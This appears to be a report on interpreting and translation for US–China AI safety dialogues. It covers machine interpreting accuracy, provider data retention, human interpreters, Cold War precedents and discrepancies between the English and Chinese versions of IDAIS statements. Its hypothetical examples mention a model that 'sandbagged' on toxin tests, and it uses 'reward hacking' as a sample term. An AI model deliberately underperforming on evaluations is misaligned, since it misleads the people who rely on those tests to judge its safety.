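Speech recognition developers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At 140 words a minute, a rate of 5% means seven errors a minute. All errors count equally, so missing a harmless filler word affects the rate as much as missing the "not" in "did not agree".

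OpenAI presents its model as suitable for regional pronunciation and specialist language. Its announcement cites a customer's test in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, where the word error rate was 12.5% lower than with any other model the customer had tried. If that is a relative figure, it could mean a fall from 8% to 7%. The result does not cover English with a Chinese accent, or Chinese with English terms in it.

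Google Cloud warns developers that overlapping speech or loud background chatter can make translations ambiguous. People interrupt each other in lively arguments, so machine interpreting is likely to be least reliable when the participants disagree. Human interpreters also struggle with interruptions, but they can tell their listeners that two people are speaking or ask the chair to restore order.

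An organiser can learn more from a rehearsal than from any of these claims. Two volunteers with the accents of the expected participants could discuss a published safety test for ten minutes while a bilingual researcher checks the captions. The volunteers should include numbers, acronyms and a few sentences with "can't rule out", and interrupt each other at least once.

### Machine help for human interpreters

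Software can also help a human interpreter instead of replacing her. A live transcript lets her read a number she didn't catch. With a term prompt, when the speaker says "sandbagging", the program finds the word in the meeting's glossary and displays the agreed Chinese translation. These tools should be useful because machines keep the list items and details that interpreters drop.

The evidence that computer aids help interpreters is encouraging but limited. Desmet and colleagues found that students interpreted many more numbers correctly when the figures appeared on a screen, but a person displayed the figures, so the test did not include speech recognition errors. *Machine and computer-assisted interpreting* (Lu and Fantinuoli, 2025) introduces newer studies of live captions and other computer aids. None of this work appears to cover AI safety talks.

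Ding's study offers some indirect evidence, because interpreters with a live English transcript produced half of the human versions of each part. On the first part of the speech, the best system beat all 13 interpreters without a transcript but only 9 of the 13 with one. On the second part of the interview, the same system beat only one interpreter without a transcript but five with one. The groups were small and contained different people, so these numbers can't show how much the transcripts helped. Ding and colleagues have a separate paper on that question under review.

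A transcript can also distract an interpreter, as a written script can, and lagging captions may draw her eyes back to a sentence she has already interpreted. A short list of numbers and unusual terms is probably safer than a full transcript, and she should be able to switch it off.

Recognition errors do much less harm in this setup. An interpreter who sees "engineering leaks" on the screen has also heard the speaker, knows that the sentence is about people who no longer write code, and can ignore the screen.

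## Machine interpreting in confidential talks

Machine interpreting could be unsuitable for a closed meeting even if it were perfectly accurate, because most services send everything people say to the provider's computers. No AI safety dialogue appears to have published a policy on this. The closest evidence comes from providers' terms and from international organisations' rules for their own meetings.

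### From the microphone to the log

In a hypothetical closed session, a scientist from an American company says, "Our newest model sandbagged on two of the toxin tests, and we haven't published that." A laptop sends her voice to a cloud service, which returns Chinese captions a few seconds later.

| Point on the way | What is there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and laptop | Her voice | Anyone who controls the laptop or the app |
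| Venue's network | Encrypted data | Normally nobody, though the network's operator can see which service the meeting uses |
| Provider's entry point | Decrypted speech | The provider and any contractor that handles its traffic |
| Provider's servers | Speech and its translation | The provider's software and, in principle, its engineers |
| Provider's logs | A copy that may last for weeks | Authorised staff, and a court or government that orders access |
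| Screen and saved transcript | Text in one or both languages | Everyone in the room, the organiser and perhaps the app's maker |

In its rules for software developers, OpenAI promises not to train models on what they send unless they agree. But for the service that runs its live translation model, it keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. The logs may include what people said and what the model produced. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, as happened in 2025, when a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered the company to preserve output it would normally have deleted. The order stayed in force for months.

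Google's terms depend on the product. For the Gemini API, its service for developers, Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a retention period of 55 days and allows authorised employees to read whatever the filters flag. The policy mentions text prompts but doesn't specify how Google treats live speech. Google Cloud also offers Gemini models. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, it stores data for up to 24 hours to speed up responses, unless customers switch this off, and may log prompts to check for abuse.

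Free versions offer less protection. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) warned that human reviewers might read what people submitted to unpaid services, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* has a similar warning for a starter edition. A participant who quietly opens a free translation app at the table could therefore expose more than the organiser's paid service does. Organisers can also be tempted to give up some protection to save money. Google's speech recognition service keeps no audio by default, but customers who let Google keep it get a discount.

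Some customers can get an agreement under which the provider keeps nothing. OpenAI offers one for its live translation service, subject to approval, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise not to retain prompts or responses after processing them. This is much better than a 30-day log, but the service still has to handle the speech in readable form for a moment, and the organiser can't inspect the servers to check that nothing remains.

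The subject of AI safety talks could also set off content filters. OpenAI runs automated classifiers over live sessions and can halt a conversation that seems to break its rules on harmful content. A classifier could mistake a discussion of toxin tests for a request for help with toxins. The Chinese participants would then lose their captions in the middle of the discussion, and a reviewer might read the flagged passage. Even customers with zero data retention can lose that protection, after a warning, if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Nobody appears to have tested how often talk about AI safety sets off these filters.

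### What a transcript does to unattributed remarks

The Chatham House Rule works partly because people remember imperfectly and take incomplete notes. A machine transcript of an 18-hour dialogue would contain about 150,000 words and show when each sentence was spoken and possibly who said it.

Only the participants have promised to follow the Rule. A hacker could still steal the transcript and publish it, and a court may order the provider to hand it over. Deleting the names afterwards doesn't help much, because perhaps only one company at the table has run those toxin tests. If the service has also kept the audio, the scientist's voice identifies her.

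A leaked machine transcript could contain serious errors as well as reveal confidential remarks. The World Health Organization (WHO) tested a commercial system on speeches from its 2024 assembly, including one in which Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) says that the machine's transcript named the United States instead of Hamas. If a transcript with a similar error leaked from an unofficial dialogue, the speaker would seem to have accused the wrong party. Colleagues who knew what the speaker had said couldn't publicly correct the error without confirming that the speaker had been there.

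Voice cloning, which ByteDance Seed's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* advertises, would make this worse. If the software mistranslates the scientist, a recording would sound like her making a false statement in fluent Chinese.

WHO's *External facing* (2026) allows staff to attend a meeting where an outside host transcribes with its own AI tool only if they treat everything said there as public. Staff may not agree to the transcription if the meeting will cover sensitive or confidential matters. At its own meetings, WHO allows only approved transcription tools, which excludes tools such as Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai.

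### An American or a Chinese service

ByteDance sells its interpreting model through its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. In Volcano Engine's data protection agreement (2025), the company promises not to disclose customers' data unless they authorise it, the agreement provides for it or the law requires it. It also promises to refer the police to the customer if they ask for data. If the police insist, it will tell the customer about the request, unless the law forbids that.

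American providers make similar promises, but a different government can override them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a suitable legal order can make an American company hand over data it stores abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A retired Chinese colonel or a former Pentagon official could reasonably refuse to use the other country's service without evidence of spying.

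Keeping the data in a neutral country doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI lets approved customers choose a region, but in Singapore, for example, that covers only storage, and the company may process the speech elsewhere. OpenAI also remains a US company wherever it stores the data.

A provider from a third country is probably easier for both sides to accept. But the app's maker may rent its speech recognition or translation from an American company, so the organiser needs a list of every firm that handles the audio. WHO's interpreters also listed dependence on a near-monopoly of AI suppliers, and the politics of where the AI comes from, among the issues still to study.

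Each delegation could also use its own country's service. That is fair, and each side may trust its own captions more, but both governments could then obtain copies of the conversation.

OpenAI, Google and ByteDance also build the kinds of models discussed in these dialogues. If the scientist with the toxin tests works for one of their competitors, machine interpreting sends her account of an unpublished failure to a rival's servers. The rival may well keep its promise not to look at it, but her employer's lawyers might still tell her not to speak.

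The newest software can have the weakest protection. Volcano Engine warns that preview versions may have fewer safeguards and that customers shouldn't use them for trade secrets. Google's 2024 terms also barred customers from using previews in finished products. Google Cloud's developer version of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate was a preview in August 2026. The most accurate system available to an organiser could therefore be one whose maker advises against using it for secrets.

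### Running the software in the room

The organiser can avoid the cloud by running the software on an offline computer in the room. Anyone can download suitable models, such as OpenAI's Whisper for speech recognition and Alibaba's Qwen for translation. The provider receives no data from the talks, so its nationality matters less. Some participants might still distrust how a model translates politically sensitive phrases.

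The laptop itself then becomes the weak point. It may save audio or text without anyone noticing, and whoever supplied it could have tampered with it. The two delegations could buy a new one together after they arrive, for less than the price of most of their plane tickets, have an engineer from each side set it up, and destroy the drive when they leave.

Accuracy is the main drawback. A laptop can only run fairly small models, which tend to recognise fewer rare terms and make more mistakes than the large models in data centres. Whisper also processes sound in 30-second segments and was not built for live use, so developers have to add software that cuts up the speech as it arrives. A cut in the wrong place can separate "we can't" from "rule out". A powerful server in the room would allow larger models but would need more equipment and somebody to run it.

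Nobody appears to have compared an offline system with cloud services on an AI safety discussion. The commercial systems that Ding tested did worse than most professional interpreters on an unscripted interview, so a weaker system on a laptop is unlikely to interpret a technical argument well enough. It may be good enough for English captions, which need only speech recognition.

Local software gives the organiser more control over vocabulary. WHO tested a system called Wordly, whose makers said that WHO couldn't train it. With an open model, an engineer can add the meeting's glossary and check the night before that the model translates "sandbagging" correctly.

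### Human interpreters can leak too

The International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) requires its members to observe the strictest secrecy about meetings that aren't open to the public. An interpreter who broke that rule could lose her career. She also retains much less of what was said than a machine interpreting server does, because her notes are a page of symbols and she forgets most of the figures within days.

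But human interpreters can break a promise of secrecy. In 2003, Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American memo about spying on UN diplomats. An interpreter may also work for one delegation, or depend on its government for her next job, and that government can question her after the meeting. China's intelligence law applies to a Chinese interpreter as well as to ByteDance. Hiring one interpreter from each side lets each listen for the other's mistakes, but it also means that each government can question its own interpreter afterward.

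Human interpreters can use cloud services too. A remote interpreter hears the meeting through a video service, and one in the booth may use a transcription program. If that program runs online, the speaker's words reach a provider just as they would with machine interpreting. An organiser who hires human interpreters to protect confidentiality has to ask what software they use.

An interpreter's judgement is useful and hard to supervise. Arzik Erzurumlu (2026), in *Beyond linguistic fluency*, describes interpreting live for television during a NATO summit when Donald Trump called Iran the "Islamic Republic of Japan". An interpreter has a fraction of a second to decide whether to repeat such a slip, which may confuse the audience, or correct it, which hides what the speaker said. In a small meeting, the interpreter can ask the speaker whether they meant Iran.

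### Who notices a mistake, and who answers for it

The people best able to catch errors in captions don't need to read them. A Chinese researcher with excellent English will watch the American speaker instead of the screen, and a colleague who relies on the captions can't check them against the spoken English.

Some errors are easy to spot. In WHO's test, a Chinese phrase about "stratified health" came out as "airplane health" in every language, which would puzzle any listener. But when a speaker reported that maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%", this came out in French and Russian as a fall "to about 70%". Listeners would have no reason to suspect from the sentence that about 30 deaths remained for every 100 before, rather than about 70.

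Listeners sometimes realise that they have missed something. *The Loop We Didn't Choose* (Vlachopoulos, 2026) summarises Matsushita's experiment with 56 journalists at a press conference on climate policy in Japan. Those who heard a human interpreter scored 4.5 out of 10 on comprehension, while those who heard a machine scored 3.7. The machine group had a "don't know" rate of 17.9%. In a safety dialogue, "I don't know" would be a good answer because it leads to a question, but smooth captions may make people less likely to give it.

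If the captions mislead someone, it isn't obvious who is responsible. In its 2024 terms, Google told users not to rely on its services for professional advice, and in its report, WHO left legal accountability for later study. Fantinuoli expects machines to become much better, but counts missing accountability among the risks of using them in sensitive settings such as courts and asylum hearings.

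Putting a person in charge of the machine doesn't solve the problem. Vlachopoulos uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who is blamed when a system fails but has little control over it. In a dialogue, that person would probably be the bilingual researcher whom the organiser has asked to monitor the captions. She can't check every line while following the discussion, and people will have read a mistake by the time she corrects it.

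With a human interpreter, participants know whom to ask about a possible mistranslation. If a Chinese engineer is angry about something an American said, the chair can find the interpreter at dinner and check what she heard, though she may not remember or may defend herself. With a machine, the simplest way to settle the dispute is to replay a recording, but a confidential meeting shouldn't be recorded.

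### What interpreters and international organisations advise

AIIC has drawn up a decision tree for event organisers, which *A Guide To Help You Talk to Interpreting Clients About AI* describes. Machine interpreting becomes an option only if all of these conditions hold:

- The interpreting isn't critical to the event's success.
- The speeches follow a script closely.
- The languages are common ones.
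- The speeches contain no emotion, humour or cultural references.

The tree also takes confidentiality into account. A dialogue in English and Chinese meets the condition about languages and probably fails the others.

AIIC's members earn their living from interpreting, so they have an interest in this answer. The association also runs a campaign, *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*, whose slogan is that the best work comes from "experts, not algorithms". The guide suggests that interpreters learn the decision tree and use it in conversation instead of giving it to clients. In *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting*, the working interpreter rpstranslations (2026) describes an American event where the machine garbled names and struggled with accents, and concludes that explaining the value of human interpreters is also "good business". The interpreter heard about the event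 from a client and did not attend it.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has more reason to want machine interpreting to work, because it pays for human interpreters and its machine tests cost about $150–300 an hour for all languages together. Yet in its *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025), ITU judged the quality insufficient for negotiations, consensus-building or highly technical or sensitive discussions. It also listed sending speech to cloud platforms as a risk, which it addressed partly by using the tools only in low-sensitivity meetings.

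The same report cited market studies that expected most of the problems to disappear within two years. ITU's *Summary record of the seventeenth meeting* (2026) reports that delegates who tried the tools that January noticed improvements, but the secretariat still considered the tools unsuitable for governing bodies and technical meetings. ITU was also developing its own AI captioning.

WHO has relaxed its position slightly. In 2025, its interpreters had 90 machine versions of speeches graded, and only one passed. They chose difficult speeches and were judging a possible competitor, though they published their method. They concluded the technology was unfit for meetings with outsiders. By January 2026, WHO allowed it in such meetings if its language staff had tested and approved the tool and somebody supervised it. WHO acknowledges in the rule that nobody can review live interpreting before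 people hear it, so supervision can only limit the damage. For internal meetings, WHO's *Internal facing* (2026) requires an enterprise agreement with the provider and a disclaimer.

Neither the EU's institutions nor the American and Chinese foreign ministries appear to have published comparable rules for confidential talks, though the ministries may well have strict unpublished ones. The UN agencies' rules come from larger and more formal meetings than a Track II dialogue, which might have 20 people at a table. A small group can more easily stop and ask for clarification, but its members may say things they would not say at a UN assembly.

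### Where machines help

English captions are probably the most useful tool for second-language speakers in a closed session. If a Chinese researcher isn't sure whether she heard "can" or "can't", she can check the screen. The captions may be wrong too, but she has heard the speaker and can ask when the two don't match. English captions also avoid translation errors, and the software can run on an offline laptop that saves nothing.

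Machine translation is also useful for reading documents before a meeting. ITU delegates found it very helpful for this, though some had found important errors in the Chinese. Readers have time to reread a doubtful sentence or show it to a colleague. If a paper is public, there is no secret to protect, but unpublished slides need a local model or a trusted translator.

These tools matter more to people who would otherwise have no interpreting or translation. In *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, Foloppe (2025) studied small delegations to the UN in Geneva, defined as those with five diplomats or fewer. Many diplomats struggle when nobody interprets a debate or translates a draft. Drawing on interviews with diplomats, Foloppe argues that AI could help small delegations take part, if their data are safe and they know how to use it. Larger delegations might gain even more, because they have more money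 and staff to use it. A scientist from a small country who joins a US–China dialogue could be in a similar position to these small delegations.

Bad interpreting isn't always better than none. In a CSA Research survey presented by the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, people agreed in only 44% of 2,256 answers that a machine was better than no interpreter. For a chat about someone's flight, a machine is nearly always better, because if it gets something wrong, the other person looks puzzled and the speaker tries again.

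People in Track II talks often save their most candid remarks for dinner, when a phone on the table may be translating. The risk of machine interpreting depends on how much damage a leak would do and whether anyone would catch a mistake, not on how formal the occasion is.

| Use | Sensitivity | Chance of catching an error | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published papers | Low | High, because the reader can check the original | Any good translation service |
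| Small talk and travel plans | Low | High, because people can ask again | A phone app |
| Public opening speech | Low | Medium, if organisers have the script | Cloud captions |
| Translating unpublished slides | High | High, if someone bilingual has time to check | A local model or a trusted translator |
| English captions in a closed session | High | Medium, because listeners also hear the speaker | A local model that saves nothing |
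| Candid conversation at dinner | High | Medium, if both people keep asking | A bilingual colleague, with phones away |
| Technical argument in two languages | High | Low, because those who need the captions can't check them | Human interpreters |
| Negotiating a joint text aloud | High | Low during the discussion | Human interpreters and bilingual drafters |

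## Meeting rules and two-language statements

Even with good interpreters, organisers have to decide who speaks which language and how fast. No AI safety dialogue appears to have published its rules on this, so the best precedents come from Cold War astronauts and nuclear scientists.

### Speaking the other side's language

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz. When the crews worked together, the Americans spoke Russian and the Soviets spoke English. According to *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project*, the American commander, Tom Stafford, came up with the idea while practising with Anatoliy Filipchenko, a Soviet backup commander, in their time off. The practice wasn't going well until Stafford suggested that each try the other's language. He recalled in 1997 that "it worked slick as a whistle".

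The Soviet commander, Alexei Leonov, said the arrangement forced the crews to be disciplined and attentive, and to speak "much more clearly", according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a web copy of NASA's history of the mission. People using a foreign language tend to choose short sentences and common words, which a native listener can usually follow despite an accent, even the one that Leonov, according to Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’*, called "Oklahomski".

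Mistakes are also easier to catch when each speaker uses the listener's language. Leonov would probably notice if Stafford garbled a Russian sentence, but perhaps neither of them would notice if Leonov misheard fast English. An American who had to say "we can't rule out that the model sandbags" in Chinese would be unlikely to mumble the 不能 ("cannot").

But the crews trained hard for this. Apollo Explorer reports that by November 1973 each cosmonaut in the main crew had his own instructor and was studying language six to eight hours a day. In February 1975, each member of the main crew had 61.5 hours of language training. They also practised from a script over an intercom, because they knew roughly what they would need to say in orbit. Nobody can script an argument about why a model failed a test, and few American AI researchers could have such an argument in Chinese.

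The mission's other language arrangements are easier to copy. NASA created the post of Russian Language Officer, which Nicholas Timacheff held from January 1973. According to Apollo Explorer, he supervised the interpreters, the contractor who supplied translators and language lessons, and the English–Russian glossary. Translators helped prepare huge bilingual documents on technical procedures and how the two control centres would communicate. An AI dialogue could likewise put one person in charge of all language work and circulate its papers in both languages.

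NASA found that communication was a bigger problem than technology in developing the mission, but "not necessarily a language problem". If an instrument failed on an American spacecraft, the crew switched to a spare and tried to carry on, whereas cosmonauts landed as soon as possible if a Soyuz component failed. Even if an interpreter had translated "the instrument has failed" correctly, the two sides would have expected different responses.

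### Speaking one's own language, or taking turns

In the opposite arrangement, people speak their own language and listen to the other side's. The Swiss Council of States, the upper house of parliament, has long worked this way in German and French. However, Swiss politicians learn each other's languages at school. Most Americans in an AI dialogue didn't learn Chinese, so they would still need an interpreter for the Chinese remarks.

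A dialogue could also alternate its working language, for example with English in the morning and Chinese in the afternoon. There seems to be no published example from AI talks. This wouldn't save money, because the Americans would need an interpreter in the afternoon, but a Chinese engineer who can't argue in English could speak freely for half the day. The Americans would also experience following a technical argument through an interpreter. More simply, whoever presents results could choose the language for that session.

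### What the Pugwash scientists did

The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, are a closer precedent for AI talks than a space mission is. *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) describes the first conference, which brought 22 scientists from ten countries to a village in Nova Scotia in July 1957. They came in a personal capacity and met without the press.

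In a letter to her father, the hostess, Anne Eaton (1957), writes that the participants were strangers and stayed silent until the physicist Leo Szilard compared their situation to that of Athens and Sparta. He then paused for whispered translations. Hideki Yukawa, a Japanese Nobel laureate, translated for two younger colleagues, and Vladimir Pavlichenko interpreted for the Soviets and a Polish professor. Pavlichenko was hardly neutral, since he was also secretary to Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group.

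Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, spoke English, Russian, German and French and sooner or later interpreted for everyone else. An organiser might now call him a bilingual facilitator. He had also written the paper on which the group based eleven agreed points. A facilitator in that position has to translate objections to his own ideas, and only someone else who knows both languages can tell whether he does it fairly.

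Cecil Powell, a British physicist, chaired the 1957 sessions that produced the joint statement. Eaton gave him much of the credit for it, because Powell restated the various views so well that everybody felt understood. Rotblat, who was also there, attributed the agreement mainly to the scientists' shared respect for facts and their trust in each other's work. However much Powell contributed, his method would be useful in AI talks. If a listener misses the "can't" in "We can't rule out sandbagging," they can still catch the meaning when the chair asks the speaker, "So the model may be sandbagging, but you haven't shown that it is?" and waits for a yes.

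By 1962 the Western and Soviet scientists could manage a good deal without interpreters. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, describes evenings in Cambridge gardens when sherry helped conversation "in broken English and ungrammatical Russian". The working groups of ten or fifteen members met in students' sitting rooms, where Dyson got to know how several of the Russians thought. By that standard, he considered the next conference, in London, "a total failure", with three or four hundred people sitting in rows in a lecture hall.

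### A time budget for one day

Suppose 20 people, ten from each country, meet for six hours, not counting breaks. The table shows how long each person could speak if they shared the time equally. These times include only original speech, not interpreting, pauses or the chair's summaries.

| Arrangement | Original speech in the day | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 360 minutes | 18 |
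| Simultaneous interpreting | 341 minutes | 17 |
| English with spoken summaries | 327 minutes | 16 |
| Consecutive interpreting of Chinese remarks only | 240 minutes | 12 |
| Consecutive interpreting both ways | 180 minutes | 9 |
| Consecutive interpreting in two separate groups of ten | 180 minutes in each group | 18 |

For simultaneous interpreting, the figures in the table are based on people speaking for 90 seconds at a time and then waiting five seconds for the interpreter to finish. The summaries take one minute after every ten minutes of discussion. A consecutive interpreter takes as long as the speaker. If she took three-quarters as long, each person would have about ten minutes instead of nine.

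The English-only meeting has the most speech, but participants probably wouldn't share it equally. In the mixed teams that Li and colleagues studied, each American took about 28% of the turns and each Chinese member about 22%. If the same ratio held here and all turns were equally long, each American would speak for about 20 minutes and each Chinese participant for about 16. The format also depends on whom the organiser invites, because someone without good English may say nothing all day. *Event format*, from the British policy discussion centre Wilton Park, tells speakers to assume that participants have "a good standard of English".

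Small groups can make up for the time that consecutive interpreting takes. In two groups of ten, everyone gets 18 minutes to speak, the same as in the English-only meeting of 20 people. But the organiser needs an interpreter in each room, and everyone misses half of the discussion. The groups could meet again at the end of the day to compare notes, though that would use up some of the time saved.

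Papers in both languages save time too. Suppose six people give 15-minute presentations with consecutive interpreting. The presentations and their interpretation take up three of the six hours, and the remaining discussion allows each person 4.5 minutes of speech. If everyone reads the papers beforehand instead, each person gets nine minutes. Second-language speakers benefit most, because a Chinese version lets them spend their reading time on the argument instead of the English.

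Consecutive interpreting also gives thinking time to anyone who understood the original. When an American speaks for a minute, a Chinese researcher with good English can check what she heard and prepare her answer during the minute the interpreter takes to repeat it in Chinese. If the two sides speak equally, she gets 90 extra minutes a day. Chinese participants who know no English and Americans who know no Chinese get no extra time, because they have to wait for the interpreter. The format therefore favours bilingual people, most of whom will probably be Chinese, and makes up for some of what they lose in an English-only meeting. The chair can help everyone else by pausing for a few seconds after the interpreter finishes.

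### From an English draft to a Chinese text

Meetings of this kind often end with a joint statement, and writing it can change the mood. Dyson's group in 1962 talked freely for three days. On the fourth, the Russians wanted an agreed text to take home, and the group spent the day "haggling over words and phrases", sentence by sentence, in two languages. Szilard said he would help them write their statement, then walked out and didn't come back. Dyson enjoyed the lesson in Russian semantics, but found that the statement covered only points to which nobody seriously objected.

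IDAIS participants also draft their statements during the meetings. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that the scientists in Venice in 2024 spent the first half of the event drafting, then presented the text to policy experts. The London participants drafted and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

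The London statement gives the clearest evidence of which language came first. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints an "English original" and an "official Chinese translation". It doesn't name the translator or anyone who checked the translation, and IDAIS doesn't appear to have published its procedure. Several signatories read both languages and could have compared the versions, but some may have signed the English before a Chinese text existed.

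The opening sentence of the first statement, from the 2023 meeting near Oxford, has at least two Chinese versions. The version CHAI printed warns of 不可容忍的风险 ("intolerable risks"), while the version on the IDAIS website warns of 不可接受的风险 ("unacceptable risks"). The difference is small, but a Chinese official quoting the sentence has to choose between them.

### Which version governs

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers such differences in treaties. If the parties have adopted a treaty as authentic in two languages, both versions have equal authority unless the treaty or the parties specify that one prevails. Readers must presume that the terms mean the same in both. If the ordinary rules of interpretation don't remove a difference, readers adopt the meaning that best reconciles the two texts, given the treaty's purpose.

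An expert statement isn't a treaty, and neither the Oxford nor the London statement has a rule on which language version takes priority. The heading "English original" on a university's website suggests that the English does, but the signatories didn't agree to this in the text.

Even governments can issue a statement in two languages without agreeing which text is binding. In the 1979 communiqué on diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses 承认, which can also mean "recognise". The State Department told the Senate that it regarded the English text as binding, but Chinese readers could still take 承认 to mean "recognise".

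Expert statements aren't binding, so a wrong word in one does less harm than in a binding agreement, but officials do read them. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a co-founder of IDAIS, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. At the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, who would probably quote the Chinese version.

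### Three sentences compared

In the two IDAIS statements below, the signatories make recommendations to governments and companies but don't promise to do anything themselves, so a translation can change only the recommendations.

| Statement | English | Chinese, translated literally | Does the request change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2026 | States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to working together to prevent these threats | Yes, separate national efforts are no longer enough |
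| London, 2026 | "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake | No |
| Oxford, 2023 | Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross red lines | Developers must prove this to regulators in order to obtain their approval | Yes, it becomes a duty to get a permit |

The Chinese version of the London statement calls on states to promise 共同努力 ("joint efforts"). The United States could satisfy the corresponding English sentence by protecting its own hospitals and power grid, without talking to China. The rest of the statement makes it less likely that the English sentence allows a country to act alone, because it gives the leading AI countries a particular responsibility for coordination. But an official who quotes only the one sentence will ask for more in Chinese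 than in English.

The figures in the London statement look like a plain mistake. "Trillions" would be 数万亿, but the Chinese version has 数千亿, a tenth as much. "Millions" would be 数百万, but the Chinese version has 数千万, ten times as much. Interpreters can make the same kind of slip with large numbers, but this one was in the written text that Tsinghua AIR published on 27 May, more than five weeks after the meeting.

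In the Oxford statement, the translator used 应 ("should") for what governments ought to do, but 必须 ("must") for what developers have to prove. The Chinese also adds 批准 ("approval"). A regulator who isn't satisfied would presumably withhold approval, so the scientists may well have meant that developers would need a permit. But a company could argue from the English text that the scientists had recommended only a demonstration.

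Some hedges also differ between the English and Chinese versions. The Oxford signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades, but the Chinese has 将 ("will") instead of "may". The London statement uses "likely" twice about damage from cyberattacks, where the Chinese has the stronger 难以避免 ("hard to avoid") in one place and the vaguer 可能 ("maybe") in the other.

The London footnote on "non-state actors" could matter more if governments borrowed it. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese version covers people acting 未经政府授权 ("without a government's authorisation"). If a private company breaks into a foreign power grid on a government's orders, the English definition can include it because it is a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese definition leaves it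 out.

### Back-translation and what it misses

In a back-translation, someone who hasn't seen the English original translates the Chinese text into English, and the drafters compare the result with what they wrote. This would have caught the wrong figures, the added "together" and the change from "should" to "must". It is especially useful to signatories who can't read Chinese, because they can compare the two English versions themselves.

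Back-translation can miss an error when the Chinese word has several meanings and the back-translator picks the intended one. If she turns 可能 back into "likely", the drafters will see a match, although many Chinese readers will understand "might". An expert can also repair a bad translation without noticing. Someone who knows machine learning will turn 奖励破解 ("reward cracking") back into "reward hacking", but an official who reads the Chinese may still think of hackers. Good translations sometimes cause false alarms, because a natural Chinese sentence often comes back in different English words.

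The word 安全, which can mean safety or security, is the hardest case. The English title of a Chinese industry framework published by Secrss (2025) translates it as "security and safety". If someone translated that title back into Chinese as 安全, the drafters would find nothing wrong, even though the English uses two terms for a single Chinese word.

Drafters can explain a word like 安全 in the text, so that readers of either language at least learn that there is a problem. Former officials and experts from the United States and China did this after four days of talks in Beijing in October 2025. Their consensus agreement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), notes that the two countries use "safety" differently and that 安全 "does not map cleanly" onto American ideas of "AI security". It then recommends official talks on both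 safety and security.

The surest check is for people who know both languages to go through the two versions together before anyone signs, as Dyson's group did. The London statement has about 70 sentences, and at three minutes each, checking them all would take three and a half hours, more than half of a six-hour day. The checkers could start with the 20 or so sentences that contain "should", which would take about an hour, and then look at the numbers, hedges and definitions. After that, nobody should change the English without changing the Chinese too.
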